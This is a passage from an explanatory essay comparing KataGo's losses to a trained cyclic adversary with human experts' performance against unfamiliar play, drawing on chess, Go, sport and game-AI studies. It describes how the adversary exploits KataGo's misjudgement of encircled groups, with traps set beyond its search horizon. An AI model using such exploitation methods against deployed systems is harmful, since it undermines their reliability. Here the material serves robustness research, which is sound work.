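More search could raise KataGo's win rate without improving its judgement of rings. KataGo might build fewer rings, or the adversary might predict KataGo's moves less well. The adversary does have this prediction problem, because its search normally assumes that KataGo plays without searching. When Wang and colleagues had an earlier version of the adversary simulate KataGo's full search, that version won all its test games.

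To test KataGo's judgement more directly, the researchers took ten positions from games it had lost to that earlier adversary while using 1,600 visits a move. Their Go expert picked the last position in each game that KataGo could still have won with best play. He chose positions where the right and wrong moves were fairly clear, since in many others a player can delay the decision by making a threat. They then gave KataGo more visits and checked whether it ranked a winning move first.

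They did the same with six positions from another sample of games, in which KataGo lost the ring only three moves after its last chance to win.

| Visits | Solved, of ten lost positions | Solved, of six short traps |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,600 | 0 | 0 |
| 5,000 | 2 | 0 |
| 50,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 5 | 2 |
| 250,000 | 7 | 4 |
| 500,000 | 8 | 5 |

The first row has zeros because the researchers chose positions that KataGo misplayed with that much search. The rest of the table shows that more search helps, though not steadily. In one of the ten positions, KataGo found a winning move at 50,000 visits, chose an inconclusive one at 100,000 and found a winning move again at 250,000. It needed between one million and 2.5 million visits to solve the last of the six short traps.

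The fully trained adversary sets harder traps. It had practised against KataGo at up to 131,072 visits, while an earlier version had faced at most 256. Wang and colleagues compared 25 wins by each version against KataGo at 10 million visits. They counted the moves from KataGo's last chance to avoid the capture to the capture itself, assuming the attacker captured as fast as possible. The average was 6.36 moves for the earlier version and 8.36 for the final one, a difference that would arise by chance only about 1.4% of the time. All of the final version's traps took at least five moves.

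A difference of two moves matters because the search can turn away from the line that leads to the capture at each extra move. The adversary evidently learned to make its decisive move early enough that KataGo's search didn't reach the capture in time. The adversary doesn't rely on deep search itself, since giving it more than its usual 600 visits a move didn't help.

Wang and colleagues also took five positions from randomly chosen games that KataGo had lost while using a million visits a move. They gave it a billion visits for each position, about a hundred times what programs typically use in tournaments against each other, and it still chose a losing move in all five. Five positions are too few to show how common such traps are, but they make it unlikely that faster computers alone will solve the problem.

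The adversary's win rate of 82% against KataGo at a million visits probably understates KataGo's weakness. The adversary lost 9 of the 50 games, and in 5 of those losses it had reached a winning position and then made a mistake. When the researchers had the adversary simulate some of KataGo's search in those positions, it found the right move every time. In two of the positions, 10 simulated visits were enough.

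### What chess players examine

People can't examine thousands of positions before each move, so they have to choose carefully which ones to examine. De Groot, who tested masters' memory for positions, also ran experiments between 1938 and 1943 on how players choose moves. He showed chess players unfamiliar positions from real games and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as they would in a tournament. His subjects included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

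In *Thought and Choice in Chess*, de Groot (1978) compares five grandmasters with five experts (strong players below master level) on the same position, which had 56 legal moves.

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Experts |
|---|---:|---:|
| First moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line, counting both sides' moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| Moves mentioned in all | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |

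The two groups examined similar numbers of moves to almost the same depth, but they chose very different moves. De Groot judged that four of the five grandmasters would almost certainly have won from the position, while all five experts missed their chance to win. He concluded that masters have an advantage because they quickly see what a position is about and so calculate the lines that matter. With only five players in each group and one position, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference in depth. Thinking aloud also leaves out anything a player notices but doesn't say.

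The records show some ways players check a first idea. In sharp positions they generally looked at forceful moves first, such as captures and exchanges. They also kept returning to moves they had already examined, following the same line further or trying a different reply. De Groot called this *progressive deepening*. It resembles tree search, which also keeps going back to promising moves. Weaker players did much less progressive deepening. One spent 28 minutes on a position and went through nine moves without returning to any of them.

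Players also considered how far they could trust their own judgement. They tried to calculate until no captures or serious threats were left, because they could evaluate a quiet position with more confidence. If they had to stop earlier, they treated the result as less certain. The search rule above gives the network's estimate the same weight whether a ring is about to be captured or the position is settled.

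However, even the final arguments de Groot's players gave for a move usually left out possibilities that mattered. They also spent less time on a move when it looked good and seemed unlikely to do harm. An odd opponent who plays badly for a hundred moves creates this situation, so a person who is far ahead might check less carefully than usual.

### Looking for the opponent's best reply

A chess player can look ahead to imagine a plan working or to find out what is wrong with it. In *Chess Masters' Hypothesis Testing*, Cowley and Byrne (2004) asked whether masters are better at finding what is wrong. They tested 20 Irish players and analysed the records of five masters and five "experienced novices", who had an average rating of about 1,500 and so were regular club players.

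Each player had three minutes to think aloud about a position and choose a move. Cowley and Byrne then read back every line the player had mentioned and asked whether it ended well, badly or neutrally for the player. They checked these judgements with Fritz 8, a strong chess program at the time. If the player judged that a line ended badly and the program's evaluation confirmed it, they counted the line as a *falsification*, meaning that the player had found a real problem with the plan.

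Over three normal positions, masters found an average of 3.2 such problems and novices 1.2. Masters also mentioned more lines, about eight per position compared with six, but this doesn't fully explain the difference, since falsifications made up about 27% of the masters' analysed lines and 14% of the novices'. Novices more often thought a bad line was good, 2.6 times each compared with 1.6 for masters, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

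The main result is also fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.039 comes from a test that looked only for a difference in the masters' favour, and a two-sided test would give about 0.08. The researchers could analyse only half of the lines, because players had left out moves in most of the others. And a master who evaluates all lines more accurately will also recognise more bad ones, so a correct negative judgement doesn't prove that the player was trying to refute the plan.

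Cowley and Byrne also showed the players three random positions but left analysing them for later. They expected masters to find fewer refutations in these positions if the skill depends on familiar patterns. That prediction matters for odd opponents because a habit of looking for refutations would help most if it still worked on unfamiliar boards.

### Depth and overlooked threats

De Groot's records give little sign that better players look further ahead, but he compared only strong players. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) followed people as they learned a new game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game is simple enough for a computer model to predict people's moves reasonably well, but hard enough to reward planning.

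The model evaluates a position by counting patterns such as three pieces in a row. It then builds a small tree of continuations, mostly following the line that looks best and dropping moves that look poor. To imitate human mistakes, it ignores some patterns at random each time it chooses a move. Fitting the model to each person's moves gave estimates of how far ahead that person looked and how often they overlooked a pattern.

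Thirty people played against computer opponents in five sessions. By the last session they were planning about one move further ahead and overlooking fewer patterns, and their strength had risen by about 90 Elo points. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Data from 1,000 users of a mobile app, who had each played at least 100 games, showed the same two changes.

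In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds for each move. With more time they planned further ahead, but they didn't play better. According to the model, they also overlooked more patterns, which cancelled out the benefit. Much as with KataGo, looking further ahead helps little if a player misses the important feature of a position.

The estimates of planning depth depend on the model. It estimates that people plan four to six moves ahead, more than the participants reported. When van Opheusden and colleagues changed the model to stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change, the estimates fell but still rose with practice. Gobet and Waters (2023), in their commentary *Searching for answers*, place the study in a long debate over whether expertise comes mainly from recognising patterns or from looking ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that the two are linked,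 since people who recognise important patterns faster can examine more positions in the same time.

### Noticing the threat

These findings suggest one reason odd play hurts people less. A person examines few lines but may choose them because they have noticed a threat, such as a nearly surrounded group. KataGo searches far more lines, but the network that failed to detect the threat also selects those lines.

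The part about KataGo is well supported. Its network supplies both the probabilities and the values in the search rule, and Wang and colleagues showed how much search it can take to overcome an error they share. The part about people is less certain. De Groot's players also chose what to calculate from their first impression, and the experts among them missed a win despite calculating about as deeply as grandmasters. A person who doesn't notice that a ring is in danger is very unlikely to discover it by calculating a few dozen moves elsewhere. A skilled player can also be so fixed on a familiar idea that calculation doesn't change their mind.

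Human look-ahead works as a check when something has already drawn the player's attention to the right place. In itself, it is probably no better than a trained agent's look-ahead. In Go, a simple question such as whether a surrounded group has two eyes could direct the player's attention, and the calculation that follows may be short.

People may also have more chances to notice the danger. In the game that Pelrine analysed, KataGo had more than 50 turns between the start of the encirclement and its last chance to save the ring. If a person had a 10% chance of noticing the danger on each turn, independently of the others, the chance of missing it 50 times in a row would be about 0.5%. Real lapses aren't independent, because someone who has decided that a group is safe may stop checking it. But a person can reconsider the position, while a frozen network repeats the same error whenever that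 position comes up.

Nobody seems to have tested this explanation on people directly. Researchers could give Wang and colleagues' ten positions to Go players of different strengths, have them think aloud, and record whether they mention the ring before they start calculating.

The published results for KataGo have a similar gap. They show which move it chose after a given amount of search, but not how many visits the saving move received. KataGo may have hardly searched that move, or it may have searched it many times and still chosen another. Raising the saving move's policy probability by hand, while leaving the network's values unchanged, would help tell these two failures apart.

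## Where human experts fail on unfamiliar play

In the Einstellung effect, a familiar solution keeps a player from finding a better one. It can draw the player's attention to the wrong part of the board, where looking ahead won't help. Experts know many more solutions than beginners do, so they might be especially easy to mislead in this way.

The psychologist Abraham Luchins demonstrated the effect in 1942 with puzzles about measuring water. Suppose three jugs hold 23, 49 and 3 litres, and the task is to measure out 20. One way is to fill the 49-litre jug, then pour off 23 litres once and 3 litres twice. A much simpler way is to fill the 23-litre jug and pour off 3. In *Inflexibility of Experts*, Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008) report that more than 80% of Luchins's participants missed the shorter method after solving five puzzles with the longer one. When a puzzle could only be solved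 the short way, 64% of them failed, compared with 5% of people who hadn't practised the long way.

### A familiar checkmate

Luchins's participants had only a few minutes' practice, so they were hardly experts. Bilalić and colleagues gave experienced chess players a position with two ways to force checkmate. One was smothered mate, a well-known five-move sequence in which White gives up the queen so that a black rook blocks its own king's escape, then mates with a knight. The other was less familiar but took only three moves. The researchers asked the players to find the shortest win while thinking aloud, and set no time limit.

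Every player noticed the smothered mate first and then looked for a shorter mate. All six grandmasters found the three-move mate, but only three of the six international masters, two of the 11 masters and none of the 11 candidate masters did. The players who had failed then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, so that the smothered mate no longer worked. All of them now found the three-move mate.

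Weaker players saw only the altered position. In a second experiment, players had five minutes to find the best move in positions where a familiar move competed with a better one. Weaker players again saw versions without the familiar move.

| Players | Average rating in the first experiment | Familiar option on the board? | Found the three-move mate | Found the best move, average of four problems |
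|---|---:|---|---:|---:|
| Grandmasters | 2,554 | Yes | 100% | 92% (with international masters) |
| International masters | 2,443 | Yes | 50% | 92% (with grandmasters) |
| Masters | 2,305 | Yes | 18% | 69% |
| Candidate masters | 2,129 | Yes | 0% | 35% |
| Class A | 1,895 | No | 63% | 91% |
| Class B | 1,677 | No | 13% | 66% |
| Class C | 1,506 | No | 0% | 47% |

In both experiments, the familiar option reduced experts' performance to the level of players rated about 600 points lower, which is three standard deviations on the chess rating scale. A player that much weaker would normally score about 3% against them. The groups were small, but the two experiments had similar results.

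The strongest players suffered least. In three of the four later problems, some players saw the best move at once. International masters and grandmasters who didn't still found it in 11 of 12 cases, but candidate masters found it in only 11 of 32. Twelve other experts who looked at both checkmates underestimated how hard the shorter one was to find. On average, they predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find it.

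Part of the failure probably came from stopping too early. Players who missed the three-move mate typically searched for only eight or nine seconds before settling for the smothered mate. In the altered position, masters needed an average of 44 seconds to find the same three moves, and candidate masters 120. Bilalić and colleagues reject the idea that the unsuccessful players gave up sooner, because the successful ones hadn't looked for longer. But weaker experts may need more time than stronger ones, and a player who already has a forced win has little reason to keep looking.

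The familiar idea also affected where players looked. In *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (2010), the same researchers describe an experiment that tracked candidate masters' eye movements. The players said they were searching for a shorter mate, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on the others they needed. The effect persisted even after the position was altered to rule out the smothered mate. Players who had first seen the position with both solutions took 78 seconds on average to solve the altered one, while a comparable group that had seen only the altered position took 37.

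A third experiment produced something close to the shortcuts that trained agents learn. Bilalić and colleagues tested 12 specialists in one opening, who all knew that Black usually plans to advance a certain pawn and that the plan fails if a white bishop stands on a particular square. The researchers showed them a position with the bishop on that square but a white knight too far away to punish the advance, so the plan worked. Four of the five grandmasters found it. The seven masters and candidate masters did not, and most of those tested had thought of the plan at first and rejected it. The weaker specialists seem to have treated the bishop as a reliable sign that the plan fails, although the reason for the rule no longer held.

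### When the familiar move is a blunder

An expert who chooses a slower checkmate still wins, and choosing the second-best move rarely makes an expert lose to a weak player. An odd opponent who is far behind can win only if the expert makes a much worse mistake, like the one KataGo makes when it leaves a dying group undefended.

Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested whether a familiar idea can make experts blunder. They gave 17 experts, with an average rating of 2,223, and 17 unrated club players up to three minutes for each of four positions. Each position resembled a familiar checkmate, but one of Black's pieces prevented it. In one position, the familiar move was still good but not the best, and eight players in each group chose it. In the other three, it lost pieces or badly weakened White's position, and no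 expert chose it. Most of the club players avoided it too.

The experts did consider the familiar move, looking at that part of the board within about 0.4 seconds on average. When the move was a blunder, they gradually looked elsewhere, but when it was merely good, those who chose it kept looking at it. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players search again when they discover that a move is a blunder, but have no such prompt when the move is good.

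The evidence for this limit is fairly thin. The experts made only 51 decisions in the three blunder positions, so they could still blunder a few per cent of the time. The only position with a good familiar move always came first, so players may have become more suspicious of apparent checkmates by the time they reached the others.

One of Bilalić and colleagues' problems also suggests that the limit isn't absolute. The familiar move there loses by force, and every player noticed it first. Among the international masters and grandmasters, 75% found the best move, as did 67% of the masters and a reported 13% of the candidate masters (impossible for a group of 12, but clearly very few). When the familiar move wasn't available, all the Class A players found the best move. The researchers give this problem as an example of how dangerous the effect can be, but they don't report how many players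 chose the losing move.

Experts probably can blunder by playing a familiar move if it is hard to see why the move loses. In Sheridan and Reingold's positions, the reason was often a single defending piece in plain view. In Go, the enemy stones around a ring should be just as visible to a person. The ability to recognise the blunder protects the expert, and KataGo's network lacks that ability when it misjudges a ring.

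### Away from familiar openings

Chess players specialise in certain openings, so a normal opponent can also take them into less familiar positions. In *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009), Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested experts on positions from inside and outside their own openings. Inside their openings, the experts remembered positions and solved problems about as well as players one standard deviation, or 200 rating points, above them. Outside them, they considered more moves but calculated less far ahead.

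A player with a 200-point rating advantage is expected to score about 76% of the points in a match, so specialisation matters between otherwise equal players. However, the study measured memory and problem-solving, not game results. An odd opponent might also take a player further from familiar positions than a normal opening outside their specialty does.

Chess960 removes nearly all opening knowledge by shuffling the pieces behind the pawns into one of 960 arrangements. In *Not all Chess960 positions are equally complex*, Barthelemy (2025) had a chess engine evaluate all 960 and found that 959 slightly favoured White, by about a third of a pawn on average. On average, the shuffled positions were close to the standard one in both White's advantage and the estimated difficulty of finding good moves.

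In *The Memory Premium*, Salant, Spenkuch and Almog (2025) studied 147,357 Lichess players whose first Chess960 game was as White. Their average rating was 1,555, so most were not experts, but half had already played at least 276 games of standard chess on the site. They won 36% of these Chess960 games, drew 3% and lost 61%, which is the expected score of a player rated about 90 points below the opponent. This gap doesn't isolate the effect of unfamiliarity, because some opponents may have been stronger or had more practice at Chess960.

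The players also kept choosing familiar first moves. On average, each available move had about a 5% chance of being chosen. Players who had used a move before in standard chess were about 4 percentage points more likely to choose it than otherwise comparable players who hadn't. This preference was about twice as strong in inexperienced players as in experienced ones. It shrank with practice at Chess960 but levelled off at about 2.5 percentage points after about 25 games.

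Relying on memory did little harm. A first move that was better by about a third of a pawn raised White's chance of winning by only one percentage point. Familiar moves were also better than unfamiliar ones on average, except when the starting position looked very different from the standard one. Salant and colleagues therefore suggest that relying on memory can be a reasonable way to save effort.

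Changing a game's rules may hurt experts more than novices. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1989 study by Frensch and Sternberg in which bridge players faced a computer under modified rules. Experts still played better than novices, but deep changes to the rules disrupted the experts' play more. Bilalić and colleagues object that new rules make a new game, in which nobody is yet an expert. Facing an odd opponent is different because the rules stay the same.

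### Surprise openings and trick plays

Chess960 takes away both players' opening preparation, but a surprise opening lets one player study the positions in advance while the other has to work them out during the game. This advantage is hard to measure from ordinary win rates because players choose the openings they know.

Park (2026), in *Engine-Equal, Human-Unequal*, illustrates the difficulty with 1,661 common opening positions that a strong engine rates as equal. In games on Lichess, results from these positions typically favoured one side by about two percentage points, even after allowing for the players' ratings. The same positions favoured the same side in separate groups of players. The side at a disadvantage also took longer to move. But Park cautions that people who choose a line may play it better than their overall rating suggests. The positions were also common, so the figure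 does not estimate how much a real surprise would hurt a player's results.

The only evidence on extreme surprise is an anecdote. In *Science of Chess (kinda?): Viih_Sou's 2. Ra3 and a modest research proposal*, NDpatzer describes about 70 blitz games, played at very short time limits, between the grandmaster Daniel Naroditsky and another grandmaster using a pseudonym. The pseudonymous player kept moving a rook to a square where Black's bishop could immediately take it, and kept winning. He attributed his wins to having studied the resulting positions, which Naroditsky hadn't. Others questioned whether he had used a chess engine, so the games are weak evidence. He was also a very strong player, not an odd opponent in the sense used here.

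NDpatzer, a cognitive scientist, proposed a better test. People of different ratings would play an engine that always starts with the same bad opening, and the engine would get stronger each time the person won and weaker each time the person lost. This would show how strong an opponent has to be to overcome the bad opening. It would also come close to testing people against an odd but weak opponent, since the engine could start at a very low level.

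Go has trick plays, which work if the opponent gives the natural reply and backfire if the opponent finds the right one. Nobody seems to have measured how often strong players fall for them. A trick play usually affects only one part of the board, so a much weaker player who gained from it would still have to keep the lead for the rest of the game.

### Left-handed opponents

Sport offers a more systematic test of unfamiliar opponents, because left-handers are rare but play by the same rules as right-handers. *Accuracy of Outcome Anticipation, But Not Gaze Behavior, Differs* describes an experiment by the sports scientist Hagemann with 108 tennis players, divided equally into novices, intermediates and experts. They watched videos of strokes and predicted where the ball would go. Each video stopped when the racket hit the ball. Half the videos were mirror images, so a right-hander's stroke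 could also appear as a left-hander's.

The players predicted left-handed strokes less accurately than right-handed ones. Experts' accuracy dropped the most, though this doesn't mean they did worse than novices against left-handers. Left-handed players had similar trouble, and they too face mostly right-handed opponents, which suggests that practice matters more than the player's own handedness.

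The same paper's own experiment tested handball goalkeepers facing penalties. Their accuracy depended on the thrower's handedness, but where they looked did not. They seem to have looked at much the same things whether the thrower was left- or right-handed, but interpreted them less well for one group. The chess players who missed the shorter mate, by contrast, were looking at the wrong squares.

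If unfamiliarity gives left-handers an advantage, they should be unusually common among top players. *Prevalence of left-handers and their role in antagonistic sports* found this in table tennis and in two kinds of fencing, épée and foil, but not in tennis or badminton. In sabre, the third kind of fencing, it found this only among women. *Handedness and Relative Age in International Elite Interactive Individual Sports Revisited* did find unusually many left-handers among elite junior men in tennis. Players may learn to cope with left-handers by the time they reach senior level, but the juniors and seniors were different people, so the comparison can't show that anyone adapted.

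Researchers also disagree about the cause of left-handers' advantage. *Performance of Elite Women's Singles Badminton Players* gives the unfamiliarity explanation but also reports a claim that some left-handers have natural advantages in attention and motor control. Left-handers don't seem to have an advantage in darts, snooker or bowling, where players don't need to anticipate an opponent's movements. That supports the unfamiliarity explanation, though faster reactions would also matter less in those sports. Under either explanation, a top left-hander is a strong opponent who wins against players in general.

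### How much people lose, and for how long

These studies tested experts on set problems or against opponents who were strong or of uncertain strength. None had experts play whole games against an odd but weak opponent.

| Unfamiliar element | Opponent | Observed cost | After more experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| A better solution hidden by a familiar one | None | Performance of players about 600 points weaker, on problems designed to mislead | Still slower on the altered problem |
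| Positions outside a player's own openings | None | About 200 points | — |
| First game of Chess960 | Other Lichess players, of uncertain strength | 61% of games lost | Preference for familiar moves weaker after 25 games, but still present |
| A strange rook move in blitz chess | Strong | Repeated losses, with the cause in dispute | Losses continued over about 70 games |
| Left-handed tennis strokes | None in the experiment; strong in elite sport | Less accurate predictions | Largest difference among experts |

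The measured declines in experts' play on unfamiliar positions are mostly gradual. Suppose an expert is rated 1,000 points above an odd opponent and would normally score 99.7%. If unfamiliar positions lowered the expert's rating by 200 points for the entire game, the expected score would fall only to 99%. A 600-point drop would still leave it at 91%, and the 600-point figure comes from problems chosen to contain a trap. An odd opponent would have to create such traps repeatedly. KataGo, by contrast, loses nearly all its games to the cyclic adversary.

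People's difficulties can also persist after the first encounter. The preference for familiar moves lasted through dozens of games of Chess960, and tennis experts still had trouble with left-handed strokes after years of play. A slightly worse first move hardly changes the result of a chess game, so players get little feedback on it, and a tennis player may go a long time without facing a left-hander. Losing a huge group of stones in Go is much easier to notice and explain, so a person would probably learn from it faster, but these studies don't test that.

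The closest thing to a direct test is the cyclic adversary's month on KGS, where many of its opponents had presumably never played it before. Its low rank there suggests that a strange style alone is not enough to beat skilled players, even in their first game against it.

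## How much of the gap comes from unequal tests

The cyclic adversary did badly against people on KGS, but it had trained only to beat KataGo. Nobody has trained a program to beat a particular person in the same way, and doing so would be very hard. The adversary played about a million training games, which would take a person 57 years without a break at half an hour per game. The person would also get tired, remember the losses and change their play, so a plan that worked in one game might fail in the next.

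Wang and colleagues could run KataGo's network on any position and test many versions of the adversary against the same victim to find the best one. They reason that KataGo must have weaknesses because nobody can compute perfect play in a game as complex as Go. People must have weaknesses for the same reason. Perhaps a weak opponent could regularly beat a Go master, and nobody knows how because nobody has been able to search for the method.

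This objection applies most strongly to finding the attack. Using it takes much less access to the agent. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005 without being able to query its network or study many of its games.

KataGo kept losing because it was frozen, but this does not explain its first loss. A frozen network remembers nothing from earlier games, so each game is in effect its first against that opponent. The fair comparison is therefore with a person's first game against an adversary trained to beat people.

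### Would a better model of people have helped?

When the adversary played people, its search predicted their replies by running KataGo's network. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a significant flaw in their test. They conjecture that an accurate model of people wouldn't have produced many more wins, because the adversary does poorly even against some other KataGo networks. They predict on the page *Human games* that the adversary would still have lost to Tony Wang.

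Even with a better model of its opponent, this particular adversary would probably still lose to a skilled human. Its search would rely on its own network to suggest moves and evaluate positions, and that network learned only from games against KataGo. Simulating some of KataGo's search helped it finish attacks that had already worked, but that wouldn't help against a person who never falls into the trap.

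But the adversary's poor results against new opponents are little evidence about whether people have their own weaknesses. It also did badly against the transformer at first, but won most of its games after further training.

Wang and colleagues also found that an attack developed against KataGo's newest network worked on a network from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. An attack developed against the earliest of the three worked poorly on the other two. They suggest that different networks have different vulnerabilities. People may have others, which an adversary trained on KataGo would be unlikely to find.

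### Adversaries trained on models of people

Researchers can't copy a person, but they can train a network to imitate people and attack the network instead. Dezfouli, Griffiths and colleagues (2019), in *Models that learn how humans learn*, used recurrent networks, which keep a running memory of earlier events, to imitate how people choose between two options. Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, recorded people doing three simple tasks and trained a recurrent network for each task to predict what a person would do next. They then trained an adversary against the imitation and tested it on new people.

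In one task, people repeatedly picked one of two options, and before each choice the adversary selected which options would give a reward. Its goal was to make people favour a particular option, but it had to assign the same number of rewards to each. People picked the target option about 70% of the time, partly because the adversary placed the other option's rewards on turns when they were unlikely to pick it, so most of those rewards went unclaimed.

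In another task, people had to press a key for one shape and hold back for another. The adversary controlled the order of the shapes, and people made nearly a quarter more mistakes than with a random order. The last task was an investment game. A person sent money to a partner, the amount tripled on the way, and the partner decided how much to return. One adversary took the partner's role to earn as much as possible, and another took it to equalise the two players' earnings. Both moved the earnings in the intended direction.

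People therefore have habits that a program can learn to exploit by practising on an imitation of them. But these tasks differ greatly from expert play. The adversary controlled the rewards or the order of events, whereas an opponent in Go can only make legal moves. The people also could not work out what was coming, while a Go player can see every stone and check whether a group is in danger. The mistakes in the key-pressing task were slips made at speed, not errors of judgement. The effects were also moderate. A shift in preference from 50% to 70% is much smaller than the change from beating professionals to losing nearly every game.

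### Chess programs tuned to beat people

Chess programs that start with a piece missing, which chess players call giving odds, provide a harder test. An ordinary program chooses its moves by assuming that its opponent plays as well as it does. This assumption does little to help it choose a move when it starts a rook down, because every move loses against such an opponent. Since 2024, volunteers have tuned versions of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, to beat people from these positions.

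The grandmaster Larry Kaufman runs the programs on his home computers. In the forum thread *One million games by LeelaOddsBots* (2025), he and a colleague explain that they start with a strong Leela network and train it on 100,000 to 500,000 games. In these games, a Leela network starts without one of its pieces and plays against networks that imitate people, such as Maia, which learned from human games. The tuned network learns from them what people tend to overlook.

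A longer search can undo this because it finds better replies than a person would. In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) let the search improve the opponent's replies only for a fixed number of visits. After that, the search keeps choosing replies in the same proportions, even if some turn out to be mistakes. The cyclic adversary similarly drew KataGo's replies from its policy head. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, ordinary search won 35% of games with 800 positions per move but only 25% with 20,000, while Joshi's search won 58% and 82%. Against people online, Joshi's method made the programs about 150 Elo points stronger.

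The results in the table come from *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) and two later reports from the project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). A draw counts as half a point for each side.

| Program's missing piece | Time per player | Human opponents | Program's score |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Knight | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | Grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman | 15–3 |
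| Rook | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 44.5–14.5 |
| Rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Players from strong club level to international master | 22–9 |
| Queen (the opponent has one knight fewer) | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 14–20 |

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best fast chess players, also lost two of these matches. Kaufman reports the scores in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* as 14–2 when the program started without a knight and 9.5–4.5 when it started without a rook.

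These losses count only partly as evidence about odd opponents, because the programs are extremely strong. They start from a bad position but play it far better than a person could, which is enough to explain their wins without assuming a hidden human weakness. People's mistakes also differed from KataGo's. In the 90-minute games, Kaufman found few obvious blunders. People typically lost their advantage in complicated positions that a master could usually solve with enough time. He estimated that, at rook odds, the difference between blitz and these long games was worth about 600 Elo points.

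A rough comparison shows how much tuning may add. Before Leela, the best result at knight odds and a similar time limit came from Komodo Dragon, another very strong program, which scored 7 out of 21 in three matches against grandmasters. Leela scored 15 out of 18 against Lenderman, and the difference between the two results corresponds to about 400 Elo points. Some of that difference may come from the different opponents, better hardware or chance.

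Part of the tuned programs' success seems to come from taking people out of familiar positions. The Lichess article *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* gives examples in which Leela chose unusual pawn structures or made an objectively worse move to avoid an exchange. Nobody has measured how much of the programs' advantage comes from such play.

The training would have rewarded any trick that reliably beat the imitation players, however strange, but the program got better at creating difficulties and did not learn to win with otherwise bad chess. This is weak evidence that human chess players have no weakness as large as KataGo's. The evidence is weak because the volunteers started from strong networks, which may never try a bad-looking plan long enough to learn that it works.

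### What people found in OpenAI Five and AlphaStar

In public matches, people can learn between games while the program stays the same. In Dota 2, two teams fight along three paths, called lanes, to destroy each other's base. OpenAI first built a program for a one-against-one version, and in August 2017 it beat several top professionals, one of whom called it unbeatable. Players at a public event then played more than 1,000 games against it, trying to win by any means.

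OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) describes three methods that players found to beat the program. In the strangest, a player repeatedly lured the program's soldiers, which are computer-controlled and march along the lane, into a chase around the map until dozens were following, then waited for the program's tower to fall. In another, the player bought items that gave them more speed at the start and used it to get an early kill. The third took more skill because the player had to land several difficult attacks on the program early on.

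OpenAI could fix such problems by training the program further. A professional had beaten an earlier version by buying an unusual item early, so the developers added that purchase to the training games. Within days, newer versions were beating other top players. The program therefore couldn't adapt between games partly because its developers had stopped training it.

OpenAI Five, the later program for teams of five, beat the world champions in April 2019. OpenAI then opened it to the public for four days to see whether unusual play could repeatedly beat it. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it won 99.4% of 7,257 games against 3,193 teams. The win rate was 99.0% without the 3,140 games that the human team abandoned.

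Twenty-nine teams shared the 42 human wins. GamesBeat reported that the first win came after 459 games. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's 'Dota 2' bot won 7,215 games against humans in three days* (2019), one team won ten games, which leaves an average of just over one win for each of the other 28. ONE Esports reported that the leading team won its ten games in a row by consistently "split-pushing", or spreading out to attack several lanes instead of meeting the opponent in one large fight. OpenAI Five relied heavily on large group fights, so this tactic may have kept it from using its main strength.

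The streak suggests that at least one team found a plan it could repeat, although most teams never won a game in the four days. But the streak doesn't show that a weak team could have used the plan. The first team to win was professional, and ONE Esports gives no skill level for the team with the streak.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, beat two professionals 5–0 in December 2018. One of them, Dario "TLO" Wünsch, later said that it was very difficult to play an opponent so unlike a human without previous experience of it (Fortune, 2019). The professionals had little chance to gain that experience because they faced a different version of AlphaStar in every game.

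The other professional, Grzegorz Komincz, known as MaNa, won a later game against AlphaStar in January 2019. He repeatedly threatened its base with a few units in a flying transport, and each time AlphaStar pulled its army back to respond. In *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, Korzekwa (2019) considers whether MaNa had found a flaw that was there all along. He thinks it mattered more that this version could see only part of the map at a time and had trained for half as long as the versions that beat MaNa.

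Korzekwa also points out that professionals don't win tournament matches by getting each other to repeat the same obvious mistake. A person who had just marched an army home for nothing would probably leave a few defenders there the next time. AlphaStar didn't adjust during the game, so MaNa could exploit its mistake without needing a series of games.

The Leela programs have had a similar problem between games. In the forum thread *Amazing results of LeelaKnightOdds-Dev* (2024), Uri Blass described memorising a seven-move opening that worked well because the program kept repeating its moves. Kaufman promised updates to keep the games from becoming a "memory test". People also adapt in less mechanical ways. Xiong had a losing record on the first day of his queen-for-knight challenge but finished ahead, and he said earlier practice against the queen-odds programs had helped him.

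### What players learn from one another

A skilled person playing a strange opponent for the first time can usually draw on other players' experience. Players publish their games, teach one another and warn beginners about traps, so thousands of people have helped to find and repair the weaknesses in one player's game. For example, OpenAI reports that one of its testers, a semi-professional, surprised a top player with a strategy he had learned from its program. The top player recognised it because another person had once used it against him.

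KataGo had no such community during self-play. It played many more games than any group of people could, but its opponents were trained the same way and misjudged rings as it did, so nothing in their training favoured attacking one.

It is debatable whether the community's help makes the comparison unfair. A test of how one brain and one network generalise should remove that help, but learning from others is part of why skilled people seldom lose to odd opponents in practice. It helps only with weaknesses that someone has already found, so an adversary trained on a model of people might find one that is new to everybody.

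### A matched test

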